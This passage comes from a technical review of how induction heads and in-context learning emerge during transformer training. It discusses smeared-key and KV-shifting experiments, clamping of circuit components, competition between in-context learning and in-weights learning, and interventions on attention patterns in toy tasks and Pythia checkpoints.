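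The one-layer result is more secure than the two-layer result. A uniform speed-up could explain the earlier jump in two-layer models, and the team trained each model only once and did not quantify the shift. The one-layer jump is much harder to explain by speed or the choice of seed, particularly as ordinary one-layer models failed to jump both with and without MLP layers. The paper also describes an earlier jump in "two-layer and larger models", but it presents smeared models with only one and two layers, so there is little evidence for the claim about greater depths. Barez and colleagues nevertheless repeat that claim in their survey, where they treat the experiment as causal evidence about how the ability forms.

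The one-layer result also bears on the most interesting rival explanation of the original co-occurrence, that models learn at this point to build on the output of earlier layers. A one-layer model has no earlier attention layer, so if it still makes the jump, the jump does not always require learning to combine attention layers. In ordinary deeper models, though, that learning could still produce other useful mechanisms alongside induction heads.

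### Medium evidence for small models, weak for large ones

Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models, with or without MLP layers, and weak for large ones. They give it the same ratings whether the claim is that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning or that these heads account for most of it. For small attention-only models, they consider their ablations stronger evidence than this experiment.

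One reason for the lower grade is that smearing makes a bigger difference in small models. The stated conclusion is also only that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large gain in in-context learning. A large model may use other mechanisms too, because it has many more heads, and some of them may combine in ways that a small model has no room for.

The mechanism may also change after the jump, even if the in-context learning score stays constant. The score measures improvement from token 50 onward, and predictions at token 50 keep getting better during training. Improving by the same 0.4 nats from this better starting point is probably harder and may require additional mechanisms.

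*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) makes this concern more serious. It examined eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task shown in a prompt's examples, appeared at around step 16,000 and then strengthened gradually. Accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt started to improve at about the same time as induction heads appeared, but it kept rising throughout training. An experiment that moves the first jump may therefore show how this ability begins without explaining most of what a fully trained large model does, so the weak grade still seems right.

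### Other uses for a smeared key

Smearing makes keys depend on pairs of neighbouring tokens, which permits induction but could also help in other ways. For example, a head could look for the first word after a line break, or distinguish "York" in "New York" from "York" alone. Such heads might improve predictions late in a text even if nothing in it had repeated. The experiment shows that smearing moves both induction heads and in-context learning, but it could in principle affect in-context learning partly through something other than induction heads.

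Olsson and colleagues compared their smeared models only with ordinary ones. Separating the explanations would require changes that also mix neighbouring tokens but don't make induction easy. The table lists three such controls and what a head that matches identical tokens would read at the end of X A B C A.

| Change to the head | Token or tokens it reads |
|---|---|
| Key mixed with the previous key (smeared key) | B |
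| Key mixed with the key two positions back | C |
| Value mixed with the previous value | A, mixed with whatever came before it |
| Query mixed with the previous query | A and C |

The first control is the closest match to smeared keys. It uses the same formula and number of parameters, and its keys also depend on pairs of tokens, but the tokens in each pair are the wrong distance apart for induction. If one-layer models with this change showed a similar jump, access to nearby tokens would explain much of the original result. If only smeared keys produced the jump, induction would be the better explanation. Fixing s at several values instead of learning it would also test how the jump depends on s.

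Checking which predictions improve would also help. A gain from induction should be concentrated on tokens that continue a repeated sequence, and removing the heads with low s should eliminate it.

An experiment on a different architecture shows how easy it is to infer the wrong mechanism from a model's success alone. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained Mamba, a model that carries a running state along the text instead of using attention, to look up values in lists such as A 2 C 3 F 9. Each Mamba layer first mixes a few neighbouring tokens in a short convolution. The models failed when the convolution covered only one token, and accuracy rose sharply when it covered two.

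This looks like the smeared-key result, but in Mamba models with the standard four-token convolution, information about a key mostly went to the next key in the list. Only one model stored it at the value, as a previous-token head does. The team found this by corrupting a key and then restoring the original activations at particular places. The experiment shows that mixing neighbouring tokens can enable recall by more than one route, but the team did not measure when the ability appeared.

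### Positional shortcuts in toy models

A one-layer model can predict repeated text without matching tokens. In one informal experiment, a small one-layer model with smeared keys, which make induction possible in a single layer, learned sequences made of a random six-letter block written four times. The model didn't need induction for this data, because the next letter in each repeat is always the one five places back from the current one. Two of its four heads learned to copy from that distance, and the other two mainly suppressed the most recent letters.

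A two-layer model reached a similar loss to the smeared model on the same task (1.40 nats, compared with 1.24) but learned a different computation. When a sequence contained two different blocks, the two-layer model tended to continue with the first and the smeared model with the second.

Varying the block length makes the shortcut less accurate but does not remove it. In another informal experiment, with blocks of 16 to 48 tokens, an ordinary one-layer model spread its attention over positions roughly one block back. This lowered its loss from about 5.7 to 2.8 nats, while its attention to the correct positions stayed near 0.06. An induction circuit formed once the second head in the layer could read the first head's output. The obstacle is therefore that heads in an ordinary layer work in parallel, rather than the number of layers itself.

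Ordinary text has no fixed repeat length, so positional shortcuts are unlikely to explain much of the jump that Olsson and colleagues saw. Such shortcuts matter more in experiments on artificial sequences, where a falling loss alone is not enough evidence that an induction circuit has formed.

### Shifting keys and values together

The closest later test of timing comes from Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*. (This is a different Xu from the one who compared Pythia and OLMo.) Their heads mix both keys and values with those of the previous position:

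k′ⱼ = α₁kⱼ + α₂kⱼ₋₁ and v′ⱼ = β₁vⱼ + β₂vⱼ₋₁.

Each head learns the four coefficients. At the start, α₁ and β₁ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and each pair of coefficients adds up to 1. Induction corresponds to α₁ = 0 and β₁ = 1, where the head takes the key from the previous token and the value from the current one.

The team trained models with about 20 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. Whenever a token reappeared, the same token followed it as before. An ordinary one-layer model had difficulty with this task. Ordinary two-layer models and one-layer models with shifting both learned it perfectly, but the models with shifting learned it much faster with half as many parameters. Ordinary four-layer models learned no faster than two-layer ones, which suggests that the advantage came from the shifting rather than from greater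 capacity.

Some of the speed may come from the starting values. With uniform random starts, about one head in 16 begins with α₁ below 0.25 and β₁ above 0.75, so a model with many heads may have one that is already close to the induction setting. The paper makes the same point about good initial values and also analyses mathematically how the four coefficients are learned. The analysis sets the query, key, value and output matrices to the identity, so matching and copying work from the start. It shows how a head can learn the shift, but not how long the rest of the circuit takes to form.

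They also included a control that the original smeared-key experiment lacked. They chose about 200 pairs of tokens, assigned a random third token to each pair, and trained models to predict the third from the first two. Shifting did not help at any of three model sizes, so it does not speed up all learning that involves neighbouring tokens.

This answers only part of the objection, because an ordinary head can solve the control task by attending one position back from the end, without a key that depends on two tokens. A stronger control would use a task that needs such keys but involves no repetition. The architecture also makes it easy to run a version of one control in the table, keeping the keys ordinary and letting only the values shift. If one-layer models then learned induction as quickly as they do with shifted keys, the usual account of why shifted keys help would be wrong.

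Xu and colleagues then trained language models with 2.9 and 19 billion parameters and reported better performance or faster convergence. Shifting is therefore useful in practice, but these results do not show when induction heads formed. To extend the smeared-key result to large models, researchers would need to measure prefix matching and in-context learning at frequent checkpoints early in training.

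## Clamping parts of the induction circuit during training

Smeared keys make one step of the induction circuit easy, but the model still has to learn the others, and the experiment does not show how long each takes. Singh and colleagues supplied finished versions of chosen steps to an ordinary two-layer transformer from the start of training, so the network had to learn only the rest. They took the idea from optogenetics, which neuroscientists use to control the activity of chosen neurons. If interacting components cause the jump, supplying enough of them should leave a smooth learning curve.

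### A task that requires induction

Each training sequence contains two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a query character from the same class as one of the two. The network has to give the matching character's label. For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the right answer is 0. The pictures come from the Omniglot dataset, and an image network with fixed weights turns each one into a vector. Most experiments used 50 classes, with one picture each, and five labels.

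The labels change at random from sequence to sequence, so memorizing which label goes with which character is useless. The trained network also did well on characters from 100 classes it had never seen and on pairs of labels that had not occurred together in training, which shows that it had learned a general rule.

The transformer has two attention-only layers with eight heads each, and its residual stream has 64 dimensions. Only the prediction after the query counts towards the loss. An ordinary training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, which made it practical to try many alterations.

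Guessing among all five labels gives 20 percent accuracy and a loss of ln 5, or 1.61 nats. The network first learns to split its probability about equally between the two labels in the sequence, which gives 50 percent accuracy and a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Accuracy stays on this plateau for a while and then jumps to 99.99 percent, at the same time as layer-2 heads begin to attend more to the correct label than to the other one.

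During the plateau, therefore, the network already carries both labels to the output in some form, but it can't match the query to the correct one. This differs from the product-of-components model, in which nothing works during the plateau.

### Prescribed activations, learning weights

Gradients still flow through the parts of the network that clamping does not replace. If the program prescribes one head's attention pattern, that head's query and key matrices have no effect on the output, so they get no gradient. Its value and output matrices still determine what the head reads and writes, so they keep learning, as does the rest of the network. The prescribed values can differ between sequences, so the program can prescribe "attend to the correct label" even though that label is sometimes in the second position and sometimes in the fourth.

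Singh and colleagues tried a seemingly simpler method, freezing the first-layer weights of a trained network in a new network. They trained three networks from different seeds and put each one's first layer into a network whose second layer started from the same initial weights as one of the three. That network learned much faster when its first layer came from the run with the same seed.

All three first layers contained working previous-token heads, but the heads stored a character's identity along different directions in the residual stream. Many directions can work, provided that the induction head reads from the same ones. The initial weights influence which directions a network uses, so a second layer starts with an advantage when it receives a first layer from its own seed. Freezing weights therefore mixes the benefit of having a finished component with the benefit of already being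 aligned with it. Clamping activations avoids most of this problem, but it works only for steps that an experimenter can specify as activations.

### The clamps in order

The team divided the induction circuit into five computations:

1. A layer-1 head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token's identity into the current position.
3. The layer-2 head reads its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the residual stream. Singh and colleagues call this routing.
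4. The layer-2 head matches its query to the key that carries the same character.
5. It copies the label at that position to the output.

The researchers then trained networks while supplying different steps of the induction circuit. To keep the circuit simple, they studied a version in which only one layer-2 head, Head 3, has to learn induction, and which still shows a jump during training.

| Steps supplied | What the network still learns | Loss curve |
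|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Plateau, then a jump lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| 1 | Steps 2 to 5 | Similar plateau and jump |
| 1 and 2 | Steps 3 to 5 | Sharper jump, about 75,000 iterations |
| 1, 2, 4 and query-key routing | Copying the label | Smooth decline from the start |
| 5 and value routing | Previous-token copying and matching | Short plateau, then a jump of about 50,000 iterations |
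| 1, 2, 5 and value routing | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |

The iteration counts that Singh and colleagues report are probably numbers of sequences, not weight updates. An ordinary run covered about a million sequences in batches of 32, which is only about 31,000 updates.

To supply step 1, they fixed one layer-1 head so that it always put all its attention on the previous token. This hardly changed the curve, even though researchers often use this attention pattern as a sign that an induction circuit is forming.

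The short sequences may be part of the reason. An untrained head spreads its attention roughly evenly over the positions it can attend to. In A 0 B 1 A, the first label can attend to two positions and the second to four, so about half of the first label's attention and a quarter of the second's go to the character it labels. A perfect attention pattern therefore makes the useful signal only two to four times stronger.

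The same clamp might save much more time with 50 character-label pairs than with two. A mathematical analysis in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* uses a simplified model in which the useful signal from an untrained first layer shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of pairs, and the time until an induction head forms grows as N². The network always learns to copy to the output first, then to match, and then to attend to the previous token. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that, on another task, supplying the final attention weights did remove the plateau.

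Clamping several layer-1 heads to the previous-token pattern also made little difference, but clamping all eight slowed learning severely. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of these heads normally help copy labels. Their ablations of the trained network support this. Removing the five heads that do not attend to previous tokens, while keeping layer 2's attention patterns intact, lowered accuracy to 34 percent. Removing the three previous-token heads in the same way left it at 99.85 percent. A clamp that sets the correct activations can therefore still delay a jump if it removes something the network needed for another purpose.

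Supplying both steps of layer 1 requires two passes through the network. A perfect previous-token layer would turn A 0 B 1 A into A A 0 B A. The first character stays the same because nothing comes before it, and the query keeps its own identity. In the first pass, layer 2 receives the vectors for this new sequence and computes its attention patterns. In the second pass, it uses those patterns but reads its values from the original sequence. Layer 2 still has to learn which characters match and how to copy a label.

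This clamp shortens the jump from about 200,000 to 75,000 iterations. In an ordinary network, the character and the label are added together in one vector, and layer 2 has to separate them. The clamp not only supplies a finished first layer but also delivers the two in separate passes. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this separation makes the task somewhat easier, so part of the shortening may be unrelated to previous-token copying. The extra help does not undermine their main purpose, because any jump that remains must come from the steps the network is still learning.

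The remaining clamps are simpler. The team supplied matching by fixing Head 3's attention entirely on the correct label, which left only copying to learn. They supplied copying by using the head's attention scores for the two labels as the network's output scores for those labels. The network then answers correctly as soon as the head attends more strongly to the correct label.

A general speed-up could not have produced the smooth decline that appeared when only copying was left to learn, although it could explain why the jump shortened from 200,000 to 75,000 iterations.

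### Three subcircuits, two of them isolated

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact to produce the jump:

- **Previous-token copying** finds the previous token and copies it forward (steps 1 and 2).
- **Matching** reads queries and keys from the right places and compares them (the query-key part of step 3, and step 4).
- **Label copying** reads the label and sends it to the output (the value part of step 3, and step 5).

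Earlier work focused on finding the right token to attend to and often treated copying as easy. The clamping experiments show that copying matters too. When the team supplied layer 1, a jump remained if the network still had to learn both matching and copying, but it largely disappeared when they supplied copying as well. The main pattern held across five sets of initial weights.

The network learned matching alone in one run and label copying alone in another, but no run isolated previous-token copying. The clamp for matching sets the induction head's final attention pattern, so the network can find the label without the previous-token head's output. The evidence that previous-token copying develops smoothly is therefore indirect. Learning it together with matching produces a jump, while learning matching alone produces almost none. This shows that the two interact, but previous-token copying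 could still have a small jump of its own. Testing this directly would require fixing how layer 2 compares characters without fixing where layer 1 writes them, which brings back the problem with frozen weights.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* independently supports the three-way division, since the three parameters that matter in its model control previous-token attention, matching and output. But its simplified transformer has no value matrices and keeps each layer's output in a separate part of the vector, so copying a token forward is built in and reading from the right place is much easier. The paper treats previous-token attention as a separate subcircuit, whereas Singh and colleagues combine it with copying. The boundaries between subcircuits depend partly on what the architecture leaves the model to learn and which clamps the experimenter can construct.

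Training the network normally and examining its checkpoints takes less computation. The team tried this too, giving the induction head a perfect attention pattern at each checkpoint and using the remaining loss to measure how well the network copied. This correctly showed that copying developed sooner than the rest of the circuit. But copying also appeared to improve abruptly, although it had developed smoothly when it was the only thing left to learn.

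The same thing happened to the single vector in the product-of-components model. The likely reason here is that the gradient carries little information about which label to copy until the network can match the query to a character. Singh and colleagues estimate that each clamped training step takes about three times as much compute as testing a checkpoint, though needing fewer steps may make up for that.

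### Imperfect and wrong patterns

The clamps set cleaner activations than a network normally produces. Even after training, many heads attend imperfectly and copy some labels better than others. Singh and colleagues tested how good a clamped match has to be. They fixed one layer-2 head at various strengths, where strength is its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. A head with a strength of 0.4 puts 70 percent of its attention on the correct label and 30 percent on the wrong one. The other layer-2 heads remained free to learn.

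At full strength, the loss fell smoothly. At lower strengths it fell more slowly but still without much of a plateau, and at zero the usual plateau and jump returned. In that case the clamped head attended equally to both labels, which gave no information about the answer, so the network learned induction with the other heads instead. A partly correct pattern can therefore change the shape of the curve, which makes it less likely that the main result depends on an unnaturally perfect pattern.

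When the team fixed the strength at −1, so that the head attended only to the wrong label, the loss again fell smoothly. The network had learned to copy both labels from the context and subtract the one the head attended to. This works because a head that always attends to the wrong label is as informative as one that always attends to the right one.

A clamp can therefore remove a plateau without supplying any part of the circuit that the network would normally learn. Singh and colleagues had sometimes seen such "anti-induction" heads when there were only two labels, but the heads did not arise naturally with more labels. The team suggests that gradient descent does not find this solution by itself because imperfect versions of it work less reliably across different pairs of labels. Faster learning with a clamped component does not by itself show that the component matters in ordinary training.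 The network must also use that component when it learns without help, and the attention patterns and ablations of the unclamped network support this here.

### Training with a single induction head

The unclamped network forms several induction heads, although one is enough for this task. Head 3, the strongest, solves about 98 percent of the training sequences by itself, and the other seven together also solve about 98 percent. Removing any of the other heads after training has almost no effect.

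The extra heads are unnecessary in the finished network, but they speed up training. The team trained the network again from the same initial weights with only one of the eight layer-2 heads switched on, and repeated this for each head. Each head learned the task almost perfectly, but its abrupt improvement came later than the full network's. A plausible reason is that all the heads can use the same previous-token heads, so each passes back some gradient that helps layer 1 learn.

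How fast a head learns alone only partly predicts how it develops when other heads are learning too. Head 3 jumped earliest when trained alone and was also the first to form in the full network, but Head 1, the second to form in the full network, was the third slowest alone. When the team trained Head 3 together with one other head, the loss curve was close to that of the full network, though the order still didn't match. Across several seeds, heads that learned faster alone tended to become stronger in the full network, but this relationship was looser than the one between a head's strength and its accuracy.

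This experiment also moves the jump without removing any step from the induction circuit. Each single-head network learns the same five computations as the full network, but later. The delay alone would look much like the effect of making one of those computations harder.

### More classes and more labels

Singh and colleagues' two changes to the data produce this ambiguity. Increasing either the number of character classes or the number of labels delayed the jump, but it also increased the number of different training sequences. With five labels, going from 50 to 100 classes raises that number from 78,400 to 316,800. With 50 classes, going from five to ten labels raises it from 78,400 to 352,800. The delays could therefore reflect harder matching, harder copying or more varied data.

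The product-of-components model shows why we can't tell which component is slow from the timing of the full jump. If any one of the three components learns at half speed, the product reaches one half after about 124 units instead of 99, and the curve is the same whichever component it is.

To separate the possibilities, the team repeated the experiment with only matching or only label copying left to learn.

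| Change to the data | Full network | Matching alone | Label copying alone | Matching and copying together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More classes | Later | Slower | About the same | Slower |
| More labels | Later | About the same | Slower | Slower |

The network probably needs more precise queries and keys when there are more characters to tell apart, and a more precise map from what the head reads to the output when there are more labels. The last column shows that supplying layer 1 is not enough to separate these effects, because the induction head still has to learn both matching and copying.

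The clamps themselves largely explain the two "about the same" entries in the middle columns. In the runs that isolate matching, the induction head compares only characters, and the program turns its attention scores directly into scores for the two labels in the sequence, so the number of other labels cannot affect the result. In the runs that isolate copying, the program gives the head the position of the correct label, so the network no longer needs to distinguish the characters. The informative results are that more classes slow matching and more labels slow copying, even when the network has nothing else to learn.

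Singh and colleagues conclude that slower matching causes the delay from extra classes and slower copying causes the delay from extra labels. The second conclusion is better supported, because extra classes might also slow previous-token copying, which has to carry each character's identity forward. No run isolated that subcircuit, so the full delay from extra classes may come from both slower matching and slower previous-token copying.

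The size of a delay in the full network is hard to infer from the delay in an isolated component. In the product-of-components model, halving one component's speed doubles its learning time when the others are supplied, from 0.68 to 1.37 units, but lengthens the time to the full jump by only about a quarter. Singh and colleagues hope that short clamped runs could predict how a dataset will affect a long one. Based on this model, it may be easier to use such runs to identify which part becomes harder than to predict how late the jump will be.

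The effect of the number of labels also varied more across seeds than the main clamping results did. Sometimes the full network learned as quickly with 15 labels as with 10. The team suggests that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. This is reasonable, but a two-example label task and a model with two attention layers provide weak evidence about vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens. Work on models with billions of parameters, such as *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, has changed the training loss instead of clamping steps of the circuit.

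### Two strategies that share a layer

The small scale did make it possible to use clamping on a harder case, in which a network can solve the same task in two ways. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) used a similar two-layer transformer with 12,800 character classes and 20 pictures of each. This time every class kept the same label throughout training. The context still contained a labelled example from the query's class, so the network could either copy the label from the context or remember it from earlier in training.

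The network first learned to copy labels from the context, then gradually stopped. It shifted to a mixed strategy that uses a label stored in the weights for the query's class, but gives that label reliably only if it appears somewhere in the context. The team calls this context-constrained in-weights learning, shortened here to "recall". To see which strategy was dominant, they swapped the two labels in the context. A network that copies follows the swapped labels, while one that uses recall still gives the stored label. Both strategies were present between roughly 3 and 20 million training sequences, as the balance moved from copying to recall.

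The network reorganized gradually. Both strategies give the right answer on the training data, so the network could change strategies without much change in its training accuracy. Most of the change was in layer 1, where heads that had attended to the previous token began attending to their own position. Layer 2 stayed much the same. When the team replaced layer 2 and the output weights in earlier checkpoints with their final versions, every checkpoint after the initial jump behaved almost as it had before the swap.

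To test whether this shared layer helps in-context learning form, they trained networks on data with random labels, where recall is useless. Networks trained from scratch got stuck on a long plateau. They then froze layer 2 and the output weights at the values reached in the ordinary run after recall had taken over. With these weights in place, the networks quickly learned to use the context.

Those weights came from a network that had once used in-context learning, so they might have kept something from that period. The team therefore trained another network on a task that could be solved only by recall and took layer 2 from different points in that run. Weights taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences allowed in-context learning to form, but earlier and later ones did not. Learning recall can thus build a component that in-context learning also needs, though the component eventually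 becomes too specialized. Because these experiments freeze weights instead of clamping activations, part of the effect could depend on how well the frozen and learning layers fit together, as it did in the 2024 experiments.

Recall affects in-context learning more than in-context learning affects recall. When the team prevented layer-1 heads from attending to the previous token throughout training, in-context learning never appeared, but recall developed at nearly the usual time. Recall, once complete, blocks in-context learning. When the team moved a network that had fully learned recall to data that allowed both strategies, it did not start using the context, whereas a network from an early checkpoint used the context for a while.

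Singh and colleagues also considered whether in-context learning appears first only because the initial weights happen to lie close to it. They identified the three layer-1 heads that supported it in the ordinary run. Removing these heads from checkpoints of that run reduced in-context learning to chance. But when they trained again from the same initial weights with those heads switched off, in-context learning still appeared, only slightly later, because the network used other heads.

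The initial weights may matter more when several circuits could solve the task. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied competition between in-context learning circuits in a simplified transformer. They found sharp boundaries between the initial weights that led to one circuit and those that led to another. They proved that a few interpretable coordinates can describe training if it starts from weights of a particular form, but they had only experimental evidence that networks that start from other weights move towards that form.

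To describe how the two strategies can both help and hinder each other, the 2025 team extended the product-of-components model. With each vector reduced to a single number and each target set to 1, their loss is

L = [(1 − abc)² + μ] · (1 − dbc)² + α(ad)².

Here abc stands for in-context learning and dbc for recall. They share b and c, which represent layer 2, so progress on either strategy can help the other. The last term penalizes the network for having both a and d, the two competing uses of layer 1. If μ is greater than zero, in-context learning alone leaves a loss of μ, while recall can bring the loss to zero. In the simulations, d is a much longer vector than a and takes longer to learn, so in-context learning forms first and recall later replaces it.

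With μ set to zero, in-context learning ends up as good as recall, and it stays because it forms first. The model therefore predicts that in-context learning should persist if the data make it as accurate as recall. In the original data, the query and its matching example were usually different pictures of the same character, which made matching harder. When the team used the same picture for both, in-context learning no longer faded. They found the same in 12-layer transformers with MLP layers, but that comparison is less complete because in-context learning had only begun to fade by the end of training even with the original data.

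## Supplying or weakening the right attention pattern

An induction circuit depends on two layers working together, so clamping it takes several separate interventions. Some tasks need only one attention pattern, which the experimenter knows in advance. For these tasks, researchers can strengthen, weaken or fully supply the pattern and observe the effect on the plateau.

### Sums over a moving window

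In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Pulkit Gopalani and Wei Hu trained small transformers to add neighbouring numbers. The input is 16 random numbers from 1 to 16. The first output repeats the first input, and each later output is the sum, modulo 17, of the input in the same position and the one before it. For an input that starts 5, 9, 14, 3, the output starts 5, 14, 6, 0. The third output is 6 because 9 + 14 = 23, and 23 − 17 = 6.

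The model has one layer, with a single attention head and an MLP. Its attention is linear, meaning the head uses the dot products of queries and keys as weights without a softmax, so the weights can be negative and need not add up to one. Gopalani and Hu chose linear attention because other researchers had blamed the softmax for plateaus. Each training step uses 256 new sequences, so the model cannot succeed by memorizing examples.

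The model soon learns to copy the first number. The loss then hardly falls for a while, and the model tends to output the same number over and over. After the loss drops, the attention pattern is easy to interpret, because each output position attends to the inputs it has to add. To follow this pattern during training, Gopalani and Hu defined an attention progress measure,

APM = Σ |A(i, j)| over correct pairs / Σ |A(i, j)| over all pairs,

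where A(i, j) is the weight that output position i gives to position j. If the head gave equal weight to every position it could see, the measure would be about 0.08. In training it rises from near 0 to near 0.8, more gradually than the loss falls. Between steps 50 and 150 it increases noticeably while the loss barely moves.

The arithmetic of the task may explain part of this lag. Without either input, a model can only spread its probability evenly over 17 answers, which gives a loss of 2.83 nats. Using one input rules out a single answer and lowers the loss to 2.77. Using both lowers it to zero. A head that attends to only one of the two right tokens therefore achieves about 2 percent of the possible improvement, so the task has something close to a threshold even though the loss has no cut-off.

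Copying a sequence also needs a precise attention pattern, with one input for each output, yet Gopalani and Hu found only a very brief plateau on that task. This fits the explanation, since any extra attention to the right token makes the copied answer more likely. The result also means that a precise pattern alone does not produce a long plateau.

### Strengthening, weakening and freezing attention

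Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention weights at the correct positions by a constant, starting at a chosen training step. Multiplying by 10 from the first step made the model learn the task sooner, and starting at step 25, 50 or 75 also helped. Multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged both the plateau and the repetitive outputs.

The jump thus comes earlier or later depending on the strength of the right pattern. But the multiplication not only strengthens the signal from the correct positions, it also multiplies the gradient that trains those attention weights by the same factor. A head that learned faster or slower would shift the jump in much the same way, so these runs do not show that attention has to be learned before the rest of the network can improve.

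Gopalani and Hu provide better evidence with a different experiment. They took the key and query weights from a trained model, froze them in a new one, and trained the new model's MLP and output layer from random starting weights. They had to freeze the embeddings too, because the attention pattern depends on them. The new model learned much faster and had no significant plateau. Also freezing the attention head's value and output weights made learning slightly faster.

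They then gave new models other components from a trained model. The plateau remained with the trained MLP frozen, and it also remained with the trained embeddings, so the embeddings alone cannot explain why the frozen attention worked.

This contrast is stronger evidence than the speed-up because all these models received finished weights and had less left to learn. If any head start were enough, the trained MLP should have removed the plateau too. In the product-of-components model, fixing any one of the three numbers brings the jump forward by the same amount. Here, the effect depends on which part is supplied, which is the kind of evidence needed to identify a bottleneck component. The frozen attention also changes the shape of the curve, which a uniform speed-up would not do.

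The comparison is not quite fair to the MLP, because the layers still being trained must align with the frozen one, as in the frozen-weight experiment of Singh and colleagues. This alignment is easier when the attention is frozen, since the embeddings it was trained with are carried over with it and the layers after it can adapt.

### One component at a time

An earlier experiment avoids part of this problem by freezing everything except the component under study. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained a four-layer transformer to fill in missing entries of 7 × 7 matrices. The matrices had rank 2, so a few rows and columns determine the rest, and about 30 percent of their entries were hidden. The loss stayed on a plateau until about step 15,000 and then dropped.

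Before the drop, the model copied the visible entries and predicted zero for the hidden ones. Forcing every attention head to attend equally to all positions left its error on hidden entries unchanged at 0.2236. By the end of training, the error was 0.0128, and the same ablation raised it to 0.2183. The jump was therefore a reorganization of the model's computation, from one that did not use attention to one that depended on it.

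The team then reset one type of component to random weights, froze all the others at their final values and trained again.

| Component trained, with the rest frozen | Loss curve |
|---|---|
| MLP layers | No plateau |
| Token embeddings | No plateau |
| Attention layers | Plateau, then a sudden drop, earlier than usual |
| Positional embeddings | Plateau, then a sudden drop just before step 40,000 |

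Attention still has a plateau when all the other components are already trained, while the MLP layers have none. This agrees with the moving-window results on a different task and with ordinary softmax attention. Frozen weights can be misleading, though. In the last row, a model supplied with everything except the positional embeddings took more than twice as long as a model that learned everything. The frozen layers probably worked with only one particular set of positional embeddings, whereas layers that learn together can adjust to each other.

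### Why a finished output layer leaves a plateau

A small mathematical model gives the same asymmetry. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied a task with T random tokens, each a vector of d numbers, in which the answer is a fixed linear map of the last token. A simplified attention layer has to learn to attend to that token and to apply the right map.

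Let α be the attention on the last token, which starts at 1/T. Let u measure how much of the right map the output weights have learned, from 0 to 1. Apart from small terms that come from the irrelevant tokens, their equations amount to

du/dt = α(1 − αu)/d and dα/dt = α²(1 − α)² u(1 − αu).

At the start, u grows slowly because the head gives the useful token only 1/T of its attention. The attention on that token does not grow until u is above zero, because attending to it more does not lower the loss until the output weights can use its content. As each quantity grows, it speeds up the other, and the loss falls sharply.

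The product αu is the share of the right answer that the model produces. With 512 tokens of 64 dimensions and the small terms included, it reaches one half after about 5,300 units of time. Supplying α from the start has a very different effect from supplying u.

If the attention is right from the start, α = 1 and du/dt = (1 − u)/64. The model reaches one half after 44 units, and its loss falls fastest at the beginning. If the output weights are right from the start, u = 1 and dα/dt = α²(1 − α)³. The model then needs about 530 units, and for more than 500 of them it produces less than 10 percent of the answer. The jump comes ten times sooner, but the plateau remains because attention starts spread over 512 tokens and grows slowly while it is small.

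In this model, supplying the attention pattern helps far more than supplying the output weights, even though the output weights start learning first in an ordinary run. The order in which parts begin to improve is therefore a poor guide to which of them causes the delay. The early rise of the attention progress measure is equally weak evidence about the cause.

The equations also suggest that repeating the relevant token in the input can help attention without changing the attention mechanism. If the token appears B times, the head gives it B times as much attention from the start, and the plateau becomes about B times shorter. Zucchet and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. In a standard two-layer transformer trained on a harder version of the task, the plateau also became shorter, but by a factor proportional to B^0.80 rather than B.

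### Adding the true pattern to the attention scores

Baherwani and colleagues tried a more direct intervention on a task they call linear maps. Each sequence has 16 random bits followed by 16 output bits, and each output bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1. A matrix A, fixed throughout a training run, records which three input bits determine each output bit. The network has to learn A from examples.

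An ordinary one-layer transformer learned this in a series of jumps. Each jump brought the loss on one output bit to zero, and in the case the team examined, two attention heads found the right input bits for that output at the same time. Knowing only some of the input bits helps even less here than with the moving sums, because knowing two of the three bits gives no information about the answer.

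The team then added c · A to the attention scores of every head before the softmax, where c is a positive constant. If a head starts with equal scores for the 16 input bits, the three correct bits receive 19 percent of the attention that goes to all 16. Adding 2 to their scores raises this to 63 percent, and adding 4 raises it to 93 percent. Training still updates the head's queries and keys, so the head could learn to attend elsewhere.

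With the added attention pattern, the model learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. On a harder version with eight relevant bits per output, the model without the pattern made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while the model with it converged in fewer than 1,000.

They found the same when the model had to predict the next state of a cellular automaton, in which each cell depends on three neighbouring cells. Longer rows lengthened the plateau, and with 512 cells no ordinary model made any progress in 10,000 steps. When they directed the attention heads towards the right neighbouring cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps regardless of row length.

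### Later attention patterns in earlier Pythia checkpoints

Ordinary text has no matrix A, so the right attention pattern has to come from the model itself. For each of four tasks, Baherwani and colleagues found the first Pythia checkpoint that gave the right answer and the checkpoint just before it. They ran the same prompt through both and replaced a head's attention weights in the earlier checkpoint with those from the later one, keeping the earlier checkpoint's value vectors and everything else.

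They did this one head at a time and picked the 16 heads that most increased the probability of the right token. Before choosing, they discarded heads whose attention to the first token had increased from every position, because many heads put unneeded attention there. Replacing all 16 patterns together closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. The tasks included repeating a string of numbers, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

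This result extends the case for attention to language models trained on ordinary text. It also shows that the earlier checkpoint's value vectors and MLPs could already turn the right attention pattern into the right answer, although they had not been trained with that pattern. Both checkpoints come from the same run, so differences between seeds do not affect the comparison.

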